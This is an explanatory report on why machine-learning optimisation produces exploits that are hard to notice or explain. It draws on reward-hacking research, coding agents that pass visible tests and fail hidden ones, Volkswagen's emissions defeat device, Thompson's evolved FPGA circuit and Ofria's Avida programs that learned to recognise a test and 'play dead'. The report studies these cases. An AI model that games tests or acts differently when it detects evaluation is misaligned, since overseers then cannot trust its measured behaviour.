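# Why machine-learning optimisation produces exploits that people cannot easily see or understand

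## What the argument says, and the terms it needs

Machine learning makes computer programs by automatic search. People state what counts as a good result, usually as a number, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the program, keeping the changes that improve the number. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the large language models behind chatbots are all made this way. Sometimes the resulting program scores well in a way its makers did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and "exploit" is a shorter word for it. Several writers argue that such exploits tend to be hard for people to notice and explain, more so than the tricks and faults in human-written code.

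### Objectives, search and parameters

A search's objective is the number it raises or lowers. It may be an error to reduce, such as the share of photographs a classifier gets wrong, or a reward to increase, such as points in a game. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradually tweaking a model's parameters until the objective improves. In a neural network, the parameters are the numbers by which each unit multiplies its inputs. The unit adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, and the results become the inputs of the next layer of units. Two networks that differ only in the values of their parameters can do quite different jobs.

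The usual way to set those values is gradient descent. The parameters start out random. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and works out a slope for every parameter, meaning how fast the error would rise if that parameter went up a little. Then it moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

new value = old value − step size × slope

With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the parameter drops by 0.02. The computer repeats this with fresh examples, often many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and then receives a reward, the adjustments make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

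Evolutionary search does not use slopes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, describes how the computer copies candidates, changes the copies at random, and breeds again from those with the best scores. To get a walking robot, a researcher might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. A candidate can be anything a computer can copy, vary and score, including source code and the shape of a simulated body. In this report, "optimisation" covers both methods.

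### Two ways of getting a program

A programmer can produce a program that sorts numbers in two ways. One way is to write out the steps: compare each pair of neighbours, swap them if the larger comes first, and repeat until a pass through the list makes no swaps. The programmer can then give the reason for every line. The other way is to score many candidate programs on whether their output is in order and keep the best one, regardless of how it works internally.

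The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the search method "Software 2.0". As the technology publisher O'Reilly presents his contrast, Software 1.0 automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 automates what they can verify. The search needs a task that it can restart, many attempts that each take little compute, and an automatic score for each attempt, but nobody has to know how an attempt earned its score.

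Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, draws the same distinction in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A character in a video game speaks a line because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei borrows a colleague's phrase for such systems, "grown more than they are built", and describes their insides as billions of numbers. By then Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million recognisable concepts in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still described much the same situation, in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

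This contrast has exceptions. People can also fail to see what hand-written code does. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests, and it went undetected for years. Evolutionary search can also produce ordinary source code that no person wrote but any programmer can read.

### The argument in steps

A specification is the objective together with the rules and tests through which the makers try to express what they want. The argument runs from there:

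1. A specification leaves out some of what its makers want.
2. The search selects on score alone, so an exploit that outscores the honest solutions wins.
3. A larger search reaches rarer candidates, and some of those are exploits.
4. Nobody wrote the winning program, so nobody starts out knowing its mechanism, the internal steps by which it turns input into output.
5. The makers' tests come from the same picture of the task as the objective, and they miss the same things.
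6. People repair the exploits they notice, and the ones that remain are the ones nobody noticed.

There is plenty of evidence that specifications leave things out. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A fuller reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, and a designer can easily forget one of these. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, argues more generally that any goal people state will be incomplete. This rarely matters between people, because the listener fills in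 the rest.

Selecting solutions by score alone does harm when dishonest solutions can also score well. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that reward hacking happens because a score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something richer, and reduces many different behaviours to one number. A weak checker, for example, may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark. The hypothesis restates Goodhart's law, the warning about turning a measure into a target. An unexpected solution need not be an exploit, though. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same power of search produced move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a very good move that startled experts.

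### What a larger search finds

Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, and every exploit outscores every honest solution. A search that draws n candidates at random finds at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 100 candidates, 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. Because exploits score highest, a search that finds any will return one. A developer who tried the 100-candidate search first would probably see only honest solutions, and might well conclude that the specification was sound.

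In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued, without numbers, that a workable hack is more likely to exist when the system and the strategies open to it are more complex, much as longer programs have more bugs. They attributed these hacks to general causes, not just to careless designers.

The invented example assumes that a search draws candidates at random. Real searches follow rising scores, so they may reach a rare exploit early if partial versions of it already raise the score, or never reach it if no intermediate step does. The outcome also depends on how rare good honest solutions are. If a perfect honest solution, with a score at least equal to the exploit's, turns up once in a million candidates, a search of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one, and the exploit usually wins because it is more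 common. Lehman and colleagues report this pattern in practice, where the loophole is often simpler than the task. With ten million candidates, both will almost certainly appear. The larger search then solves the problem if the score ranks the honest solution higher, but if the two tie, exploits outnumber honest solutions by about a hundred to one.

Experiments bear out this mixed picture. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings, and varied the size of the networks along with other things that widen the search. For five of the nine rewards, performance on the true goal fell as the agents grew more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. More recently Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents, language models that write and run code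 over many steps, a set of visible tests and then scored the finished programs on hidden ones. Extra rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between the two scores, and the worst cases often got worse. Yet the more capable models had smaller gaps. (The gap also catches programs that merely have bugs, so it overstates deliberate trickery.)

An exploit can be rare among the candidates and still be easy to see, which the arithmetic leaves out. For one of the flawed rewards in Pan and colleagues' study, the agent controlled a car at a motorway junction. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the main road fast but left the passengers stuck. Anybody watching the simulation could see this exploit, even though it took a larger network to find it. The claim that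 exploits are hard to notice therefore needs separate support.

### Tests, repairs and what remains

Part of that support comes from the way people test. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used an evolutionary repair tool called GenProg to fix a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught the fault.

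Rudner and Toner give a more serious example, a tool at Amazon that rated job applicants after training on the résumés of people the company had already hired. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this. The standard safeguard is a held-out test, which checks a system on examples not used in training. If those examples had been the résumés of other past hires, the test would have rewarded the same preference. Rudner and Toner think that people usually notice crude exploits before a system is put to use, and that policymakers should worry about the exploits that tests don't reveal.

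Trying to fix an exploit can make the problem worse. In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of small self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When Ofria made the inputs random, selection favoured programs that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by chance. There is evidence that penalising detected exploits can have a similar effect on coding agents. Ofria caught both tricks because he could measure replication rates outside the test.

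The last step of the argument gives a reason to expect that surviving exploits are unnoticed ones, but it does not establish how many there are. There could be thousands or none. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of exploits by 2020, but such catalogues do not help much in estimating the number, because they can only include exploits that somebody has spotted.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), Schneier makes the full argument by combining two claims. The first is that AI systems find solutions people would not expect, because they consider more kinds of solution and lack the shared context that leads people to rule most of them out. The second is that even a programmer reading the code may be unable to see how a system reached its answer. If both are true, a system could subvert a set of rules without anyone finding out. Programmers will notice a driverless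 car that keeps up its speed by spinning in circles, and will correct the goal. Schneier worries about the less obvious hacks, "the ones we'll never know about because their effects are subtle".

The two claims rest on different cases, however. Schneier's examples of unexpected solutions include a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the rear. People saw this and could explain it in a sentence. His example of opacity is Deep Patient, which predicted diseases from the records of about 700,000 people without giving reasons. He does not describe it as exploiting anything. The recommendation systems that learned to push extreme content come closest to combining an unexpected solution with opacity, but Schneier reports that Facebook's research had already found the effect. The joint claim was therefore a reasonable inference in 2021, but it lacked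 a clear example.

### Three places to look

A person who wants to catch an exploit can look at the output, the test results or the mechanism. The output is what the system produces or does, such as a diagnosis, a piece of code or a robot's movement. The test results are the output's scores. Two more of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes show how differently these checks can turn out.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved the score nearly tenfold, so they looked successful from the test results alone. But people watching could see a tall pole with a heavy top topple over and swing its foot into the air, so they could tell what was wrong without studying the creature's control network.

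In the other experiment, small networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ate the right objects and scored well, so neither their output nor their test results looked suspicious. But they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the networks did the opposite of whatever had been right the time before. The exploit was visible in the mechanism because the networks were tiny. A different test would also have revealed it, and randomising the order of the objects did stop it from working.

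Test results, output and mechanism are each difficult to use as evidence about a large system, for different reasons. Test results are the easiest to check, but Zhao and colleagues argue that once agents write more code than any developer can review, tests are the only oversight left. Output is poor evidence when the concern is that the system is hiding something; Amodei compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Barez and colleagues survey a large and growing set of methods for reading the mechanism, but say it is unclear whether these can yet deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

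## Volkswagen's emissions software: an exploit written by people

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Engineers deliberately wrote the software that produced this behaviour; it did not come from a training or search process. The case can therefore serve as a baseline for how hard an exploit is to notice and explain when somebody knows exactly how it works.

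### The test and the two modes

Nitrogen oxides are exhaust gases that contribute to smog. US regulators measure how many grams of them a car emits per kilometre, and the limit for these cars was 0.043. For the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a rig that holds it in place while its driven wheels turn against resistance. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main schedule, called FTP-75, imitates a city trip of 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h and takes about 31 minutes. The schedule is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer therefore also knows in advance what the car will be doing at every second.

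The objective therefore measured one short, predictable drive as a proxy for all the driving the car would ever do. In the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted how it exploited the difference between the two. In about 2006, its supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the stricter limits due in 2007 and attract enough American buyers. Their staff wrote software that recognised the official test and ran the engine in a mode that met the limit. On the road, the software switched to a mode that cut back the emission controls, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

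The cheat let Volkswagen avoid some drawbacks of cleaning the exhaust. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. In the larger 3.0-litre engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed, the software injected less urea solution into the exhaust, which meant a smaller tank, more luggage space and fewer service visits.

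### Measurements on the road

European researchers had found that diesel cars exceeded their limits on the road by a factor of four to seven on average. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted comparable American figures, so it commissioned the West Virginia University study that exposed Volkswagen's cars. The study did not set out to find cheating. The university's team, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), put the award at about $69,000.

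For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) loaded portable gas analysers into three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. Cars A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but car A stored nitrogen oxides in a trap and car B broke them down with urea. Car C was larger and also used urea. The study did not name the makes, but West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. The averages below are in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre; the limit was 0.043.

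| Drive | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | no test |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | no test |
| City, San Francisco | no test | 0.815 | 0.053 |

The Los Angeles city route allows the best comparison with the laboratory, because it largely follows the streets on which regulators had modelled the original test cycle. Car A emitted about 45 times as much there as in the laboratory, and car B about 50 times as much. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, whereas every road trip began with a warm engine. Traffic was slower than in the test, but that could hardly explain a 45-fold difference. Car C stayed near the limit everywhere except in the hills, so a urea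 system could evidently work outside the laboratory.

Thompson and his team could tell that something was wrong but not what it was, and they did not conclude that anyone had cheated. They had found no fault codes in the cars, and they took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that cars A and B were "operating as intended". To explain why car B did so much worse than car C, they suggested, among other things, an undersized catalyst or a control strategy that saved urea.

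### Eighteen months of questions

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then tried to find the cause. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department, employees learned of the road results in March 2014, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October they blamed driving patterns and technical issues. They offered repairs, including a software update described as an improvement. The update also helped the software recognise tests by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

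CARB ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions. The regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Volkswagen's supervisors approved a script for a meeting on 19 August 2015 that would have continued the concealment, but one employee ignored it and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rig and on the road. On 3 September the company formally admitted to a defeat device, the legal term for such software, and on 18 September the EPA issued a public notice of violation.

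Even then the regulators did not know everything. In March 2015 Audi had told CARB that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the problem, and CARB had approved the new models for sale the next day. In November Audi admitted that the 3.0-litre cars did contain a defeat device, and it was still admitting further elements in July 2016.

### What the firmware contained

The admission gave the public few technical details. Contag, Li and colleagues supplied many of them in *How They Did It* (2017). They studied the engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch that manages fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. They got its firmware, the software stored on the unit, from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify engines. The enthusiasts also traded Bosch documents that explained what each block of the code did.

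The test-recognising logic sat in a block with the unhelpful name "customer-specific acoustic condition". In a version from 2009 it worked like this:

1. When the engine starts, the code checks that temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits. If they are, it sets a variable to 1, which stands for a test.
2. During the drive, it keeps track of the time and the distance covered.
3. It compares the distance with seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that fits a particular driving profile at that moment, and several of the profiles closely match official tests.
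4. If the car leaves the band between a pair of curves, the code rules out that profile for the rest of the drive.
5. Once it has ruled out all seven, it sets the variable to 0, and other parts of the software change to their road settings.

The code thus treated every drive as a test until the way the car was driven showed otherwise. This was safer for Volkswagen than the opposite default, because a car that wrongly stayed in test mode would only run clean for longer than necessary. But in 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They decided to start the cars in road mode instead and to add the steering-wheel check. They could connect the failed parts with the cheat because they knew what the software was for.

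To find the logic in other versions, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff, which searches for the structure of the check and ignores its name. It looks for places where the code reads two different curves at the same point in time and compares one distance with both. It then extracts the curves and works out whether a published test cycle fits between them. Of 963 firmware images, or stored copies of the software, it successfully analysed 924, usually in under two minutes each. It found the logic in 406 of them (44%), and in 333 at least one pair of curves was active. In 247 images the researchers could confirm that the variable changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. (These are shares of a collection of files and say little about the share of cars on the road.)

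CurveDiff only finds cheats of this design. When the researchers examined a Fiat 500X by hand, they found a timer instead of curves. The software cleaned out the nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, which is about how long standard tests last. The Bosch documents were more explicit in this case, labelling one group of settings for "homologation" (official approval) and the other for "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study came out.

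### What investigators could use

Once people knew where to look, they could locate the exploit in the software. A single variable controlled which way the engine ran, and a handful of curves set the value of that variable. Anyone who can read a flow chart can follow this explanation, which covers hundreds of versions of the software.

Investigators could also find people who had known about the software. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form in the American cars. Other engineers objected that autumn. In November the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand heard a briefing on the software, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Shortly before the admission in 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents,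 many of which the company later recovered.

This evidence of knowledge supported criminal charges. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced three felony counts against the company and the indictment of six executives and employees. James Liang, an engineer, had already pleaded guilty. He admitted that he and others designed the software to cheat the tests, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*.

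It is less clear who wrote the code. Volkswagen admitted that its employees and those of an outside engineering firm had designed and created the function. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code on the control unit. Their evidence suggests that Bosch wrote it and the carmakers switched it on by setting its constants. In both accounts, identifiable people made the decisions.

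### Was the written code any more transparent?

None of this helped anyone outside the company notice the cheat. The first cars with the software were 2009 models, but suspicion arose only after exhaust measurements made in 2013. A premium car can contain 100 million lines of code, and regulators did not review them. The firmware study came after the admission and depended on leaked documents and on earlier research into the same device. An outsider would have learned nothing even from the function's name.

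Regulators and researchers trying to catch other defeat devices mostly turned to better driving tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the agency's new screening for defeat devices to a week after its first notice, and CARB told manufacturers that it would use enhanced test procedures. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for third parties that also relies on testing vehicles, because the devices are part of sophisticated code that is difficult for them to evaluate.

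The objection seems right about noticing the exploit. Human authorship may even have made matters worse, since the people who understood the software spent almost a year and a half giving regulators false explanations. Engineers surprised by their own optimiser would have had less to hide at first, although they would still have had a commercial motive to hide what they found.

The remaining difference is how easily investigators can explain the behaviour once somebody has noticed it. Some people already knew why Volkswagen's cars behaved as they did, and one employee could settle the regulators' question by speaking up. If a trained network had behaved in the same way, the staff could have truthfully said that they didn't know why. Investigators could have shown that the car ran differently on the test rig, but to explain it they would have had to work out the mechanism from the network's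 parameters, with no email or design document to guide them.

The law would also apply differently to a learned defeat device. American rules define a defeat device largely by its effect, which is to make emission controls less effective in normal driving, so a learned one might still qualify even if nobody intended it. The conspiracy charge, however, required people who had knowingly agreed to deceive, and with a learned device there could be no such people.

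### Schneier's hypothetical engine

Schneier uses the case for a thought experiment in which someone asks for engine software that gives the best possible performance while still passing the emissions test. A human designer could not build in Volkswagen's cheat without understanding that it was a cheat, but an AI system might arrive at the same design without understanding this, unless its programmers had also required the engine to behave the same way whether or not it was being tested. In Schneier's account, the programmers would be satisfied with the result and nobody would realise what the system had done.

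Schneier's story is hypothetical, and he gives no example of an optimiser producing such engine software. The first half is plausible, since Volkswagen used ordinary cues such as time, distance and steering angle, and Ofria's programs evolved to recognise a test without anyone intending it. The second half goes further than the Volkswagen case supports. The West Virginia team found the discrepancy without reading any code, and the same analysers would work just as well on a car with a learned controller. But somebody would have to test the car on the road, and American rules did not require this for passenger cars when the team made its measurements.

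## An electronic circuit evolved in 1996

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex (not the Thompson who measured the cars) used an evolutionary search to create an electronic circuit on a real chip. The search scored each attempt only on its performance. The resulting circuit worked perfectly, but Thompson could not explain how, whereas Volkswagen's engineers understood their software because they had written it. The circuit was not an exploit, because it did the job Thompson wanted. It is still a good test of whether people can explain what a search produces, because he and a colleague later made a determined attempt to find out how it worked.

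### A chip without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, which a computer can turn into a different circuit by writing new bits into its memory. It had a 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical function such as AND, and pass on either the result or a neighbour's signal. Thompson's paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes using a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each cell needed 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

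The circuit had to tell two tones apart. The inputs were square waves, which alternate between a low and a high voltage, at either 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second) or 10 kHz. The output had to hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit can do this easily if it has a clock, or a resistor and capacitor, to time the waves against. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. The cells reacted within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

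The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation the computer copied the best string unchanged and made the other 49 from parent strings, favouring those with high scores. It often joined parts of two parents, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. It tested every string on the physical chip, never in simulation. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

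To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second tones at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in random order, and added up the output voltage over each one. The score was the difference between the totals for the two frequencies, regardless of which was larger.

Thompson had to correct this score to block a shortcut. A circuit that connected its input directly to its output should have scored zero, because a square wave is high for half the time at either frequency. But the equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones (about 0.7% apart, judging by Thompson's correction), so such circuits earned points. The search got stuck on them because no small change improved their score. Thompson therefore multiplied each tone's total by a slightly different constant, chosen so that a direct connection scored zero.

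### From a constant voltage to a clean answer

No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. Thompson connected the output to an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, and photographed the best circuit's signal as it improved.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
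| 1,100 | Almost steadily high for 1 kHz only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

The high and low outputs swapped places between generations 1,400 and 2,800, which did not affect the score. At generation 2,550, the waveforms would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer", as Thompson puts it. By the end, further selection had removed these visible signs of an unusual mechanism along with the errors, so a person who saw only the final circuit's score and output would have found nothing odd.

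### Why the search did not keep to digital logic

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output normally sits at one of two extremes, called 0 and 1. The transistors can also produce voltages in between. Designers avoid having to think about these by letting a signal loop back to the gate it came from only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle first. They can then reason about the circuit in terms of 0s and 1s, without considering the transistors.

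Designers need such simplifications. Without them, Thompson explains, they would have to consider equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit. Instead, they break the system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at larger scales.

An evolutionary search does not work from a description of the circuit, so it does not need a designer's abstractions. It changes some bits, measures the chip's output voltage, and keeps whatever scores better. Any physical effect that raises the score can become part of the design. The abstractions limit the search only if somebody builds them into the score or the set of candidates, and Thompson deliberately did neither. He wanted to see what the silicon could do when nobody forced it to behave digitally. He thought the result used much less of the chip than a human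 design would have, although he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson traced every wired path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then had a program pick cells at random, freeze each one's result at 0 or 1, and leave it frozen if the score did not drop. Some cells had effects so small that the program could not detect them until several cells were frozen at once. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

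This left 32 cells that he could not freeze without harming performance. Some of them had no wired path to the output, so an engineer working from the wiring diagram would probably have deleted them. Freezing one of these in the top-left corner caused only unwanted pulses or a short delay. Freezing another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though the result it computed was not sent to any other cell. This cell also carried two signals between its neighbours, but freezing it did not affect them. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected nearby ones through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

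### Heat, position and other chips

The circuit could measure time only by the behaviour of its own parts, which changes with temperature. During the search the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues overstate this sensitivity when they write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

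Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the search recovered perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Other evolved circuits have been more fragile. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a set rate on a modern FPGA, then copied it to three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third gave a signal with a completely different frequency. A simple oscillator the team designed by hand ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four of the chips, which shows that the chips themselves differed.

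More test tones would not have revealed this kind of dependence, because the extra tests would have used the same chip in the same room as the search. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He expected this to help but did not promise success, because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports successfully repeating the tone experiment on current hardware, so his original result was not a fluke of one obsolete chip.

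### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and Paul Layzell set out to explain the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (*Communications of the ACM*). They warned that observing a working circuit from outside may reveal little about how it works, because its output mostly reflects what the specification demanded. An evolved circuit also may not divide into parts with separate jobs, which is how engineers usually explain circuits. Some of their methods were closer to neuroscience than to engineering.

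They first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drew the corresponding diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. When the input goes high, the gates in A and B block every feedback loop in those parts, and both parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Part C contains a loop that holds the current output. The output changes only after the input drops again, and it reaches the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the drop.

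The circuit therefore tells the tones apart by how long the input stays high, which is 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one. But for nearly all of that time nothing in the circuit seems to be happening. When the input drops, the circuit responds correctly to the length of a pulse during which it was inactive. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they tested it in several ways:

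- They measured the chip's power consumption, which depends on how fast its internal voltages are changing. It returned to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and saw no activity during the pulse.
- They built a detector on the chip for glitches too short to see from outside. It caught none.
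- They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulation never told the tones apart.
- They rebuilt the circuit from separate small chips. This version did not work either.
- They went back to the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams.

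The diagram could not explain how the circuit worked, because the mutations that gave the circuit its ability had not changed its predecessor's digital logic. They had only altered details such as where a cell took an input that its function did not use.

Thompson and Layzell did explain most of what happens after the pulse. Part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and B and C turn the differences in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. They understood this step well enough to reproduce it in simulation. They also explained the unconnected cells, which fine-tuned the delays of the signals from A to B and C. The cells all lay on or right beside the path of these signals, whose timing was critical, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

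The researchers could not explain how part A retains the length of the pulse. They guessed that some unknown capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges while the input is high, but could not confirm it. They had ruled out most other possibilities, including heat from the circuit's own operation.

An incomplete explanation can still be enough to assess a particular risk. A circuit with unusual dynamics might run correctly for a long time and then suddenly fail, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds would not detect this. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the whole circuit worked, but they could show that the logic returned to the same stable state every time the input went high, so they judged long-term failures of this kind highly unlikely.

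The circuit is strong evidence that a search can produce something experts struggle to explain. It had only 32 working cells, and the people who analysed it included the person who had run the experiment. However, they struggled partly because they could not observe some signals without disturbing them, whereas a computer can record every number inside a trained neural network exactly.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

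The circuit made unplanned use of the physical chip, but it was not an exploit. Lehman and colleagues class it among the unexpected but valid solutions. If Thompson had wanted a design for mass production, the circuit would have needed to work on every chip of its type. The same 32 cells would then have counted as an exploit, because his score left out that requirement.

In a later experiment, the use of the medium did defeat the purpose. Jon Bird and Layzell describe it in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell it in *AI Finds A Way*. The researchers wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, at 25 kHz. They removed the capacitors that would normally set its frequency. Their score rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, for coming close to 25 kHz, and for holding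 steady over a two-millisecond sample.

One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Bird and Layzell worked out that it was a radio receiver. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the circuit amplified radio waves from computers nearby. The waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a high score.

The exploit was therefore visible in the output and could be explained in a sentence. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell found it difficult to clarify exactly how the circuits that really did oscillate worked. In this experiment, at least, the exploit was easier to explain than the genuine oscillators, so an opaque mechanism is not in itself a sign of an exploit.

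### Programs that evolved to recognise a test

Charles Ofria's self-copying programs behaved differently because they were being tested, as Volkswagen's cars had, whereas the tone circuit and the radio did not. The programs ran in Avida, a software world in which each "organism" is a string of commands that can mutate when it copies itself. Avida runs organisms faster if they perform certain tasks with the numbers they receive, so they also copy themselves faster.

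Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from the benefit of being robust against harmful mutations. He needed copying speed to stay constant, so his system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test.

The organisms that evaded this test stopped copying themselves when its unvarying numbers appeared. This would have done little to slow their reproduction in the main environment, where the numbers varied, and it guaranteed a pass, because an organism that makes no copies is not faster than its parent. Any mutation that sped up copying in the main environment could then pass the test too, and organisms with both traits multiplied. In the magazine Discover (2005), Ofria describes them as deciding to "play dead", but the behaviour could evolve without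 any intention to deceive, because a cue distinguished the test from the main environment and the test deleted organisms that failed to respond to that cue.

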